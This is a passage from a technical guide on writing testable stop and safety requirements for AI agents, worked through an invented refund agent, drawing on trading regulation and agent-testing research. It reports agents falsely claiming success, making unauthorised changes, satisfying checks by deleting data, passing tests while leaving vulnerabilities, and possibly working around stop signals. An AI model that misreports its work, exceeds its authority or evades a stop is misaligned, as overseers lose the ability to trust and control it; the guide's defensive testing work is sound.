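The automatic switch-off would probably have caught Power Peg, which mostly repeated the same action. But the shop would have to choose carefully what to count. A limit of 150 refunds would hold losses to $6,000, but normal activity would trigger a false stop every five minutes. Repeat refunds on the same order would be a better sign of trouble.

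The EU also requires a second stop outside the firm. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires a trading venue to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks because it technically cannot do so itself, or if the order book contains erroneous duplicates. A payment provider that could freeze the shop's refunds on request would offer similar protection, even if the shop's own systems had failed.

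These rules appear not to have changed. Better Regulation's legal database entry *Article 12 Kill functionality* records no known changes to the article since it began to apply on 3 January 2018. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) still relied on the requirement to test at double the past peak. The non-binding briefing adds that firms should consider retesting an algorithm after changing the logic of its kill switch.

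Precise rules do not guarantee good practice. A 2024 review by ESMA and national regulators found that most firms had built in the required checks on outgoing orders, but that they often implemented and governed these checks differently, and not always robustly. Oddly, trading algorithms still have to meet more exact stopping rules than the systems the AI Act classes as high-risk, even though ESMA notes that AI used for algorithmic trading is currently outside that group.

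### What carries over to agents

Much of the trading regime would suit agents with little change, especially its treatment of work that a program splits into parts. ESMA says that limits on child orders alone are not enough, because many small orders can each pass while their total is far too large. Sub-agents create the same problem: if the shop capped each refund at $100, the agent and its sub-agents could still pay one customer $40 five times. The shop needs a limit on the total refunded for each order, whichever agent sends the request.

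ESMA also expects a firm that uses an outside supplier's algorithm to be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. A shop that rents its refund agent from a software company would want to have the same power in its contract and to test it.

The process plant's method of setting a deadline also applies to agents, but it requires knowing how fast harm can occur. Chemistry and pipe size limit how fast a tank can heat up, but nothing physical limits the refund agent to 30 refunds a minute. At 60 a minute, the shop's $6,000 would be gone in two and a half minutes, before the manager had decided to press stop. The deadline is therefore only as reliable as the control that limits the refund rate, and that control must be somewhere the agent cannot change it, such as in the harness or at the payment provider.

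A more basic difference between machines and agents is that a machine has a known list of moving parts. A tester can count the motors on the drawings and check that each one has stopped. An agent can start sub-agents or schedule jobs while it runs, so a list of what has to stop may go out of date. The trading rules partly deal with this by requiring a firm to know who or what is responsible for every order, but all those orders go to venues that keep records of them. An agent may act through dozens of unrelated services, some of which may offer no way to cancel a request.

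A machine also stops without interpreting the signal. Pressing the stop button on a saw opens a circuit and cuts power to the motor, whatever the saw is cutting. If the shop sends its stop signal to the refund agent as a message, the model reads it along with the customer's claim and the rest of the conversation. It might stop at once, finish the claim first or mistake the message for part of the customer's complaint, and it might respond differently the next time. Perez adds that a sufficiently capable system could deliberately work around an attempt to stop it. A category 0 stop avoids the problem because revoking a token does not require the model to understand anything. A category 1 stop depends on the model to finish its records and then stop, so its test has to cover the model's behaviour as well as the switch.

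## Writing a stop requirement that a test can fail

A shop might write that its refund agent "must stop promptly and safely when told to". No tester could show that the agent had broken this rule, because it leaves open who may give the order, how long "promptly" is, what has to stop and which condition counts as safe. Perez finds similar gaps in the law, where none of the forty instruments fully sets out how people should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve or when the system may run again. The kill-switch bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would have the Department of Homeland Security publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days of enactment, and those could fill some of the gaps.

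### The core formula

A testable stop requirement is that, after a stop signal at time *t*, no side effect appears on any observed channel from *t* + *T* until an authorised restart, where *T* is the stop deadline.

In symbols, let *C* be the list of observed channels and *r* the time of the authorised restart. Let *N*(*c*, *a*, *b*) be the number of side effects that channel *c* records between times *a* and *b*, counting those of the agent and of everything it started. The requirement is then:

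*N*(*c*, *t* + *T*, *r*) = 0 for every channel *c* in *C*

A single late entry in the ledger fails the test. If the manager presses stop at 16:00:00 and *T* is 20 seconds, a refund entered at 16:00:21 is a failure, regardless of what her screen shows or why the refund went out.

Without *T*, the requirement would only be that the agent eventually stops, and no finite test can refute that. An agent that is still sending refunds after an hour, or even a week, might stop in the next minute. Computer scientists call this kind of requirement a liveness property, meaning that something good must eventually happen. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the standard formal definition, under which any run so far can still continue in a way that satisfies the property.

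A safety property requires that something bad never happens. If a run breaks it, there is an identifiable point at which it does so, and nothing afterwards can repair the breach. "No refund later than 20 seconds after the signal" is a safety property, because the late refund stays in the ledger however well the agent behaves from then on. (The word "safety" is a term of logic here, and applies even where nobody could get hurt.)

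With a deadline, a test can refute the requirement but never fully confirm it. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) describes a separate class, called guarantee properties, that a finite record can always confirm. "The agent pays at least one refund" is an example, since one entry confirms it. A stop can't be confirmed this way, because a ledger that has stayed empty for an hour may still receive an entry in the next. The specification therefore also needs an observation period. To cover the nightly job, the tester has to watch for at least 24 hours or move the scheduler's clock forward in a test copy.

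The claim of "no side effects" also covers only the channels listed in *C*, because nobody can watch every system an agent might change. If the refund agent can also issue store credit through a separate tool, and the shop watches only the payment provider's ledger, the agent could issue credit without violating the formula. The safest way to draw up the list is to start from the agent's credentials. Every system they allow the agent to change needs an observed channel, and where the shop has no channel, it should withdraw the credential.

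The shop also has to decide whether looking something up after a halt counts as a failure to stop. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents a server health check, sent a halt partway through, and counted any further command as a failure. Every command in that task only read information, so an agent that ignored the halt and finished the check would fail Munirathinam's test but pass the formula above. Counting commands better measures whether a model obeys, but side effects matter more to the shop, which wants the money to stay in its account.

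### The fields around the formula

**Authorised source.** ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), the full text of TS 8200, defines a controller as an authorised human or other external agent. A specification has to name these people and rules and state how the harness recognises them. Munirathinam's halt is a line of text that a server adds to the output the agent is already reading, and the paper concedes that a malicious server could send one to manipulate an agent. The refund agent reads customers' messages, so its harness should accept a stop only through a channel that customers cannot write to.

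**Scope.** A stop can cover one action, one agent, an agent with all its descendants (its sub-agents and scheduled jobs), or the whole service for all users. A scope that is too narrow leaves sub-agents running, and one that is too wide cuts off users who should have kept access, as in a case in Perez. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and the company withdrew the models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. A tester should therefore check that everything inside the scope stopped and that everything outside it kept working.

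**Side effects allowed before the deadline.** Munirathinam's standard permits an agent that receives a halt to take only the minimal step needed to leave the system in a safe state. The requirement needs to define "minimal" with a number, because otherwise an agent could spend its 20 seconds processing as many waiting claims as possible and still stop on time.

ISO/IEC defines a **safe state** as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. That definition is too general to test, but the supporting rules are more useful. A state should last long enough for someone to test it, qualified people should be able to observe it, and an uncertain state counts as unsafe. So if nobody can tell whether an order record matches the ledger, the shop has not reached its safe state.

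**Evidence to keep.** *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a fault called self-attestation, in which a check relies on a value supplied by the thing under test. Accepting the agent's own "stopped" message is an example, so the evidence has to come from somewhere the agent cannot write to. Bhardwaj and colleagues also keep a log in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so a later change to an entry causes a mismatch. The final entry, which holds the verdict, has no later entry to protect it, so a copy of its fingerprint has to go to a system outside the run's control. Perez notes that cutting the power may also destroy or corrupt the records needed to reconstruct what happened.

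**Condition for restart.** The formula applies until an authorised restart, so without this field a watchdog program could end the quiet period by restarting the agent after a minute. Anthropic's two models returned in stages, after the company trained a filter to block the bypass that prompted the order. The shop could likewise require a named manager to record the cause and its repair before the agent runs again.

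### Deriving the deadline

The 60 seconds calculated earlier for the shop is an upper limit. The shop can require a shorter time, and a manager who has decided to stop the refunds may not want to lose another $1,200 before they end.

Suppose the shop will tolerate $400 of refunds after the stop signal. The agent and its sub-agents together pay 30 refunds a minute at an average of $40 each, or $20 a second. The deadline *T* is the tolerated loss divided by the rate of loss, which here is $400 divided by $20 a second, or 20 seconds.

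The engineers then divide the 20 seconds among the required steps. The split below is invented, but a tester can time each step separately.

| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The signal reaches the harness of the agent and of both sub-agents | 3 seconds |
| Each harness begins refusing new refund calls | 2 seconds |
| Calls already sent to the payment provider finish or expire | 10 seconds |
| Margin for clock differences and measurement error | 5 seconds |

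A quick calculation shows whether the time budget fits the dollar limit. The agents can keep sending refunds for the first 5 seconds, which is 2.5 refunds on average. If the provider takes up to 10 seconds to pay, another 5 may have been sent but not yet paid when the manager pressed stop. That makes 7.5 refunds, or $300, and leaves $100 for the margin.

The weak point is the 10 seconds allowed for calls in progress, because the shop doesn't control the provider. If the provider slowed down and took 30 seconds to pay each request, the last refund could land 35 seconds after the signal. By then 17.5 refunds, worth $700, could have gone out. Speeding up the harness would barely help, since it accounts for only a few of those seconds. Each request could instead carry an expiry time, after which the provider must refuse to pay it. If the provider doesn't support expiry times, the shop can cap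 the number of unanswered requests. That limits the money at risk but not the time, so the shop would also have to accept a longer deadline.

The calculation also uses an average refund size. If a single refund can be as large as $100, ten of them could cost $1,000. A $400 limit that had to hold in every case would allow only four refunds, or 8 seconds at the usual rate, so the budget above would be far too long. The shop has to state whether the limit applies on average or in every case.

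### The empty pass and the control run

An agent with nothing left to do satisfies the formula. So does a test in which the stop signal never arrived, because there is no *t* to count from.

Engineers who formally verify designs know this problem well. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives the example of a rule that every request must be acknowledged within 10 time units. A run with no requests satisfies the rule, even if the acknowledgement mechanism doesn't exist. This is usually called a vacuous pass. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes an estimate that about 20% of specifications pass vacuously the first time engineers formally verify a new hardware design, and that these passes always point to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

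Agent software has the same fault. Bhardwaj and colleagues examined the automatic checks that decide whether an agent has finished its work, in a catalogue of tasks they had released. They found 47 checks that an agent could satisfy by removing the thing to be checked. One task was to repair a set of accounts, and the check confirmed that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. The agent could have passed by deleting everything, because an empty set of accounts meets both conditions. The agent was told not to delete rows, but nothing checked that they were still there. All 47 checks had survived review, which isn't surprising, because each line of such a check is correct on its own.

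A stop test needs a control run with the same claims, faults and timing, but no stop. The test passes only if side effects continue in the control run and end in the stop run.

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) shows how much a control run can change the result of a stop test. The benchmark measures whether signals placed in an agent's surroundings can halt it during a malicious task. With no signal, 99.5% of Gemma4-31B runs went to completion, but only 37.8% of GPT-5.2 runs did, because the model refused to continue in the rest. A tester who skipped this baseline could have credited the signal with stopping the roughly 62% of GPT-5.2 runs that would have stopped without it.

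Munirathinam designed the health check so that work always remained when the halt arrived, and ran controls to confirm this. The controls also exposed a flaw in how Munirathinam measured whether agents had noticed the halt, which was to search their final messages for words such as "recuse", part of the signal's name. The search gave a false positive in one control run, where no halt had been sent, because the test account was called "recuse-demo" and the word appeared whenever an agent listed the running processes.

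Before the refund agent's control run, the tester prepares work for the agent, its sub-agents and the nightly job. At 30 refunds a minute, 20 minutes of work requires at least 600 valid claims. Each sub-agent needs its own claims, and the nightly job needs at least one failed request to resubmit. If any of them is inactive during the control run, the tester hasn't tested whether the stop reaches it.

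A quiet control run should be recorded as "not tested" rather than as a pass or a fail. Bhardwaj and colleagues apply a similar rule to their log checker, which signals an error both when it finds a bad record and when it cannot verify one. They also will not publish one set of measurements until the apparatus has reported both a success and a halt. The shop can copy this by breaking the stop on purpose, for example by disconnecting one sub-agent from the button, and checking that the test then fails.

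### Limits for safe operation, with task success scored separately

The companion requirement covers the time before anyone presses stop. It lists limits that must hold at each stated level of stress and calls for a separate score for the agent's task success.

Safety and availability, the share of its normal work that an agent can still do, have to be scored separately because an agent can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose the payment provider is slow while 1,000 claims come in. One agent settles all of them but pays 10 customers twice. Another switches to its degraded mode, prepares every refund and leaves a person to release them. A single score for claims settled correctly without help would give the first agent 99% and the second zero, even though only the first broke a limit. With separate scores, the second agent passes on safety and scores lower on availability.

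ISO/IEC draws the same line. A system can be in a safe state while failing to operate as specified, and it can operate as specified while in an unsafe state. The document's example is an AI system that wrongly predicts a borrower won't repay and blocks the loan. That is a failure, but it does not put the system in an unsafe state. The rejected borrower might not agree, and a customer waiting for a refund might not either. If delay does real harm, the shop should make it one of the limits, for example that no valid claim waits more than three days. (A promise to pay every valid claim "eventually" would be a liveness property again.)

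| Condition of the payment provider | Limits that must hold | Valid claims settled without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Replies within 1 second | No order refunded above what the customer paid, and no refund paid twice | At least 95% |
| Takes up to 8 seconds to reply | The same | At least 80% |
| Takes 30 seconds or more, or does not reply, for 10 minutes | The same, and no new refund requests | None required |

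These figures are also invented. The last column needs a minimum in good conditions because, as Alpern and Schneider point out, a safety property can never require that something happens. An agent that refused every claim would meet every limit in the table. It would fail the 95% minimum, as would an agent that enters degraded mode on an ordinary day and stays there.

The shop can estimate in advance the delay that degraded mode will cause. In a 10-minute outage, 300 refunds would wait for a person to release them. If the staff can release five a minute, clearing them would take an hour. If that is too slow, the shop can hire more people or find a second provider, but it should not loosen the limits.

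The stop requirement also has to hold at every level in the table. The third level is the most revealing, because the agent's requests are going unanswered and the shop may not know which of them the provider will eventually pay.

### Rewriting a vague clause

The AI Act's stop-button clause, Article 14(4)(e), is a good clause to rewrite because it specifies almost none of the fields. A version for the shop might read as follows:

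| Field | Requirement | Loophole it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised source | Three named managers, using the stop button, or the automatic rule on repeat refunds | A customer's message stops the agent |
| Scope | The agent, both sub-agents, anything else they start, and the nightly job; staff can still issue refunds by hand | The shop passes by shutting its whole payment account |
| Stop deadline | 20 seconds from the manager's press, or from the moment the rule fires | The clock starts only when the harness receives the signal |
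| Allowed before the deadline | At most 10 refunds, however many calls carry them | One last call pays 500 customers |
| Observed channels | The provider's ledger, the store-credit log, the order database and the job scheduler | The agent switches from refunds to store credit |
| Safe state | Within 5 minutes, every order record agrees with the ledger or carries a flag for a person | The agent halts after paying a refund but before recording it |
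| Evidence to keep | The time and sender of the signal, and a copy of each channel's records, stored where the agent cannot write | The agent's own report is the only proof |
| Condition for restart | A named manager records the cause and approves or cancels each pending request | The backlog goes out as soon as the agent restarts |
| Test conditions | Every stress level in the table of limits, with a control run at each and 24 hours of observation | The tester presses stop on a quiet afternoon |

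The restart row closes a gap in the formula, which counts side effects only until time *r*. A harness could hold 200 refunds in a queue throughout the test and release them when the manager restarts the agent. Every number in the test would be correct, but the customers she was worried about would still get the money.

Two other rows seem to conflict. The agent may not change the order database after 20 seconds because it is an observed channel, yet the shop has 5 minutes to flag doubtful records in it. A separate program that cannot pay refunds should do the flagging, so that the agent's own changes still end at 20 seconds. In the terms used for machines, this is closer to a category 0 stop followed by a clean-up than to a category 1 stop.

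The specification still lacks a required number of test runs and a limit on how many may fail. It can also go out of date. If someone gives the agent a new tool next month for sending gift cards, the list of channels will be missing one, and the old test will still pass. The shop could prevent this by having the harness reject any tool whose effects have no observed channel.

A specification can still have loopholes after its author has closed every one they can think of. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their 47 checks, the checks accepted none of 209 deliberately ruined pieces of work, but those same pieces had guided the repairs. When the researchers ruined the work in new ways without changing the checks, the checks accepted 23.3% of it. The shop would do well to ask someone who had no part in writing its specification to design an agent that passes the test and keeps paying refunds.

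## Detecting failures that raise no error

The refund agent's specification defines failure, but a tester still has to notice when one happens, and a silent failure, such as a refund to the wrong customer, raises no error.

### Knowing the right answer

A test oracle is whatever a tester uses to decide whether a result is correct. A program that adds up invoices has a simple oracle, because anyone with a calculator can find the right total. Agents are harder to test because several responses to one request may be acceptable, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. If a customer reports a torn jacket, a full refund, a partial refund and a replacement could all be reasonable. The shop's staff could decide a few hundred test claims by hand, but they could not check the 1,800 refunds the agent issues every hour.

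The easiest substitute is the agent's own report of success, but it is a poor one. Advani compared such reports with database records on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). In AppWorld, which simulates apps for email, shopping and payments, an agent can end a task by recording success or failure. Advani examined 1,879 failed runs in which the agent had recorded an outcome. The agent had recorded success in 1,425 of them (75.8%).

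That figure is a share of failed runs, not of all runs. It covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two recorded success whenever they finished. The models also date from 2024. Newer models did better on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, and succeeded in 8,146 of 9,876 runs. When they failed at airline and retail tasks, they claimed success 45% to 48% of the time. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, they did so after 3% of failures. Advani doesn't claim that the checking caused the difference, because only one set of tasks allowed it.

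A tester who can't know the right decision on every claim can still check something narrower.

### Comparing the outside system before and after

The tester can copy the order database and the payment ledger before a run, copy them again afterwards and list every difference. If the agent had one $40 claim to settle, the list should contain one new ledger entry and one updated order record. *Agent-Diff* (2026) applies this method to tasks in business software. Each test lists the changes the task should cause, and the agent fails if it makes any other insertion, deletion or update. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with a correct version in 507 business cases. This comparison exposes ineligible refunds and duplicate records.

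A check for only the requested change would miss any unauthorised changes the agent made as well. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task contained a trap, such as a second email with the same subject. The agent changed something the user had not authorised in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal.

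Part of that second figure comes from vacuous passes. In 45 tasks, the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked a question before acting, so the goal check had nothing to test and every run passed it. In the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal also made an unauthorised change. That is the better estimate of how often an agent that completes a task also does something unauthorised, though the traps may make it too high for ordinary work.

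Comparing copies made before and after the agent acts can reveal changes only in the systems the tester copied. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an approved database update that succeeds but also leaves a notification nobody approved. A comparison of the database alone could miss that notification. The method can also miss changes that cancel out. If the agent marks an order as refunded and then changes it back, the two copies match, although another program may have acted on the record in between. In a live shop, staff and customers change the same records as the agent, so the method works best in an isolated test copy of the shop.

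### Rules that must always hold

An invariant is a rule that must hold no matter which decision was right. For example, the refunds on an order must never exceed what the customer paid. If a customer paid $100 and the ledger shows three $40 refunds on the order, the $120 total breaks the rule, although each refund looks normal. A shop can check this on every live payment without knowing whether any claim was valid. But the check would miss a single $40 refund to a customer who returned nothing.

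Rules cover only the kinds of failure that their writers anticipated. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for security flaws in code that agents had written or repaired. They ran seven agent frameworks on 150 security tasks and obtained 1,030 usable run records (traces). Automatic security checks flagged 252 pieces of code that had passed the available functional tests. The researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 170 silent failures.

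In one task, the agent had to repair code that passed outside input to the operating system as a command. It added a limit on the input's length and renamed some variables but left the dangerous command in place. The code passed its tests because they used only harmless input. The 170 cases don't give a general failure rate, since the researchers chose tasks partly to find more examples of particular flaws, and every framework used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini.

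*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) reports a similar limit in a personal-assistant agent that Wu runs, with about 40 scheduled jobs. Wu reviewed 15 silent failures and found that the automatic checks in place beforehand would not have fully caught any of them. In 12 cases, no check had covered that kind of failure. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from happening again. Checks like these are therefore much better at preventing repeat failures than at finding new kinds.

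A rule can also stop working without anyone noticing. Wu found 67 checks that had run an empty piece of code for months and passed every time. Wu discovered them after deliberately breaking something to test a new check, which did not fail. The shop can do the same by adding a $120 refund to a $100 order in a test copy and confirming that the alarm sounds.

### Reconciling two independent records

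The shop's order database and the provider's ledger should match for every refund. If an order is marked "refunded" but the ledger has no matching entry, the agent has reported a false success. If the ledger contains a refund that the order database lists as failed, the provider may have issued it after the harness timed out.

The shop needs to match individual refunds, because the totals can agree even when some refunds are wrong. Suppose both records list 450 refunds worth $18,000, but the provider paid one customer twice and another not at all. The shop would find these two mistakes only by comparing refund IDs. It also has to allow for normal delays, since a refund may appear in one record before the other.

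Reconciliation misses any error that reaches both records. If the agent approves a refund for the wrong customer, the order database and the ledger will both show the wrong name. The records must also come from separate sources. If a nightly program overwrites the order database with the provider's data, the two records will match even when the agent's original entries were wrong.

Wu uses the same method for scheduled jobs, comparing the list of jobs that should exist with the jobs the computer will run. Wu built this comparison after a new job passed its tests but never ran because nobody had added it to the scheduler. For a stopped refund agent, the comparison could reveal a retry job that should have been removed but is still waiting to run.

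An empty result can mean that the check itself failed. In Wu's longest silent failure, backups failed for 60 days because the operating system was denying access to a disk. It was also blocking the tools used to investigate, so they returned empty results, which were recorded as normal. A ledger query with an expired password might likewise return no refunds even if some had been issued. The tester can guard against this by issuing a known $1 refund from a separate account and checking that the query finds it.

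### Related inputs whose outputs must agree

Metamorphic testing compares the results of related inputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer to any of them. If a tester rewords a customer's claim without changing the facts, the agent should make the same decision. If the tester removes the receipt from a claim, the refund shouldn't go up. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) dates the method to 1998 and explains that it saves effort mainly because one such relation can serve for any number of tests. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), an agent benchmark that also injects faults, compares the system's final state instead of the wording of the replies.

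An agent can satisfy a relation and be wrong both times. For example, an agent that pays every claim in full would pass the rewording test. A model may also answer the same question differently on another day, so the tester should repeat each version before attributing a difference to the wording.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) applies the idea to the tools an agent relies on. An API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another. Some APIs ignore a search condition they don't recognise and return a plausible result that is too large, which *SilentProbe* (2026) calls a "silent drop". Dip and colleagues sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs, and 11 of them failed silently on at least one request. In the worst case, the returned count was 691 times too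 large.

The check tests whether three counts are consistent. Suppose the shop has 1,000 claims, of which 300 are unpaid. The agent requests the number of unpaid claims, but the tool ignores the word "unpaid" and returns 1,000. The harness then requests the number of claims that are *not* unpaid and the number of all claims. With a working tool, the first two counts add up to the third, since 300 + 700 = 1,000. The faulty tool ignores the condition again and returns 1,000 each time, so the first two counts add up to 2,000 instead of 1,000.

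The check would miss a consistent error. If the tool always counted 50 disputed claims as unpaid, it would return 350 and 650, which still add up to 1,000. The check can also raise a false alarm when some claims have no payment status, because those claims may appear in neither of the first two counts.

### A second model as judge

A second language model can read the agent's transcript and judge whether the task succeeded. This is attractive for questions that no fixed rule covers, such as whether the agent misread a customer's complaint. Researchers often score these judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen failure as more suspicious than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

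Advani tested five judges on tau2-bench with several sets of instructions, and none scored above 0.65 at detecting false successes. Giving them the full task specification didn't help. Confident language misled the judges, and they rated a transcript as more complete when the agent claimed to have finished, whether or not it had. On AppWorld, where agents leave no closing message, the judges took a long series of actions as a sign of success. All five judges are more than a year old, so newer models may do better.

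Judges need to see what happened as well as what the agent wrote. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let judges use tools to inspect files, databases and other evidence. This raised their F1 score by an average of 0.13, but only to an average of 0.72 out of 1. F1 combines the share of positive verdicts that are right with the share of positive cases found. Where a program can read the result directly, it may be the better choice. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared both methods with human verdicts on 120 tasks. The coded check agreed with people on 113 tasks, and the model judge agreed on 95.

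Advani also trained simple detectors to recognise false success from patterns in the transcripts. When each method could flag 10% of tau2-bench runs for human review, the detector caught 72% of false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the runs the detector flagged were false alarms.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, warn that scores like these can overstate a detector's skill. Across their 660 airline and retail runs, failed runs tended to be longer, so transcript length alone scored 0.640 and the number of steps scored 0.716. But on retail tasks alone, transcript length scored 0.456, slightly worse than guessing. A detector that relies mostly on transcript length could therefore fail when the shop gives its agent a different kind of work.

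Tools that try to name the step where a run went wrong have a similar problem. On test sets where agents mostly failed by giving up, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time without reading anything. This is partly because of how the researchers labelled the data. Only 66 of 596 failures had a step after which the agent could no longer complete the task, and for the rest the label marked where the agent gave up. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how much a method improves on the best simple rule, which seems reasonable for a buyer to ask for.

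Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif's own detector, which compares the model's internal activity with its activity in successful runs, scored 0.787. With 1% of all runs failing and the detector set to flag 10% of good runs, only 6% of its alerts were correct. In 1,000 refund claims with 10 failures, it would raise roughly 105 alerts, of which about 6 would be real failures. The shop could use such a detector to decide which claims a person reads first, but not to clear the rest.

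### People reading the output

Wu's system had 4,286 unit tests, each covering a small piece of code, and 827 automatic checks of its configuration and behaviour. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic indicator showed normal operation. The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. People reading the system's output caught about 70% of them, often because a report was missing or a summary looked shallow.

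In one incident, an invalid character in some text caused an error, and a logging mistake passed the error messages to a model as if they were news. Although every part of the system worked as its designer intended, the model wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the system sent it out as a routine report.

Wu's figures describe one system with an unusually attentive operator. Wu counted only failures that had got past the automatic checks, so the tests were bound to look bad. Wu also classified the incidents with help from an AI assistant, and nobody independent checked the results. The 70% figure shouldn't be applied to other systems, but the study shows that a system can pass thousands of tests and still have failures that a reader notices.

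Wu now sets aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user would. The shop could do the same with a random sample of settled claims, each with the customer's original message, although a sample will miss most rare errors. A refund to the wrong person may look ordinary unless the reader checks it against the order.

### Acting on a failed check

Noticing a fault helps only if it changes what happens next. Dip and colleagues tested this with SilentGuard, a harness that checks each tool result before the agent uses it. The agents had to count how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions, using a tool that returned wrong counts without raising an error. Seven openly available models attempted 36 tasks twice under each of six kinds of fault, and also attempted them with a working tool.

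| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers with a faulty tool | Correct answers with a working tool |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| The harness warns the agent | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| The harness warns the agent and says it may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| The harness withholds the suspect value | 1.7% | 84.9% |

The warning alone had almost no effect, although the agents often noticed it and mentioned it in 40% of the wrong answers that followed. Permission not to answer helped much more, but wrong answers still ranged from none to 59% depending on the model. When the harness withheld the value, no model gave more than 4% wrong answers. Among three newer models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, a warning cut one model's wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%, but the other two still answered wrongly more than half the time. Withholding the value cut the average rate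 of wrong answers across all three from 70.2% to 0.5%.

However, agents using SilentGuard mostly stopped answering when the tool was faulty. In 95.8% of those runs, they said the count could not be determined, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most real tools work most of the time, so Dip and colleagues also estimated the results if a quarter of runs had a fault. Without a guard, agents would answer 90% of tasks and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. With SilentGuard, they would answer 67% and get 3.3% wrong.

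The 1.7% applies to faults the check could detect. After finalizing the design, the researchers wrote six new kinds of fault and tested them without a model. On these, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%. An alternative that tried to repair bad counts did worse on these faults and marked 49 wrong repairs as verified.

When the harness withholds a value from the refund agent, the claim could go to a person instead. If the harness can't confirm the amount a customer paid, the agent shouldn't be able to issue the refund, however confident its explanation sounds. Checking a result by repeating the request is risky when the request moves money. On another benchmark, Dip and colleagues found that sending every call twice repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run.

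### What would show a refund after the stop

Suppose a sub-agent pays a refund at 16:00:21, one second after the deadline. A judge that reads only the agent's transcript would probably mark the test as passed, because the agent reports that it has stopped. The four channels in the shop's specification give better evidence.

| Channel | What it could show | When it would miss the refund |
|---|---|---|
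| The provider's ledger | A payment at 16:00:21 | The provider has accepted the request but not yet paid it |
| The store-credit log | New credit on a customer's account | The agent refunds the customer's card |
| The order database | An order newly marked as refunded | The sub-agent pays but never updates the record |
| The job scheduler | A retry job that is still waiting or has just run | A sub-agent pays the refund directly |

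The ledger is the strongest evidence, but the tester should compare it with the order database to find which claim the payment belongs to. A network traffic log would also help because it could show the request leaving the shop before the provider pays it.

None of the four channels would show a disclosure of customer data. Suppose a sub-agent looks up a parcel on a courier's website after the stop and enters the customer's name and address. No money moves and none of the shop's records change. The site needs no password, so the shop would not have found it when listing channels from the agent's credentials. A network log might show the connection, but encryption would normally hide what the sub-agent sent. It would be safer for the harness to block outside lookups as well as payments once someone presses stop.

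## Putting an agent under stress and measuring whether it stays safe

A ledger check can catch a double refund only if one happens during the test. The refund agent may not encounter a slow payment provider or an incomplete message on an ordinary day, so the tester has to create those conditions.

A testable stress condition names the disturbance and gives its intensity and duration, as in "The provider takes 30 seconds to answer each request, for 10 minutes." Two testers who follow that condition will run much the same test. "The provider is slow" only names the disturbance. A rule to "test under stress" is vaguer still, because whoever runs the test could choose a disturbance too mild to matter.

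### Six kinds of stress

The conditions below are invented for the refund agent.

| Kind | A testable condition | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Load | 60 claims a minute for an hour, double the shop's peak over the past six months, the multiple in the EU's trading rules | Alarms and records fall behind |
| Tool errors and delays | The provider takes 30 seconds to answer, for 10 minutes | The harness resends requests and the provider pays twice |
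| Stale or false data | One order record in 20 omits an earlier refund, for an hour | The agent refunds the order again |
| Lost messages between agents | One handoff in five arrives incomplete, for an hour | A sub-agent acts without a fact it needed |
| Long history | The refund limit appears once, followed by 200 claims in the same conversation | The agent no longer follows the limit |
| Pressure | A manager's message demands an empty queue within 15 minutes | The agent approves claims without checking them |

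Long histories matter because an agent can stop following an early instruction that nobody has withdrawn. Coding agents working on complex code drop prohibitions such as "do not modify the database", according to *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026). In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), longer tasks and unreliable tools each reduced the share of constraints that agents kept. The drop was larger for explicit user requirements than for common-sense ones, which is a concern for a shop that relies on a written refund limit.

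Pressure is the hardest kind of stress to measure. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) adds graded levels of pressure to tasks with explicit limits, such as a budget or a banned tool. The levels can rank two messages, but they can't show that one applies twice as much pressure as the other. A tester should therefore save the exact wording of each message, including any warning that a budget is nearly spent, because such a warning may change how a model behaves.

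Pressure can also affect whether agents stay within a limit they share. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built a simulated company in which five service agents deal with the same customer under varying performance pressure. Each agent's payment can be within its own approval limit while the total exceeds the company's cap. The customer's case closes successfully even when this happens, so the researchers use the payment ledger to check whether the total stayed within the cap.

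### How a fault injector works

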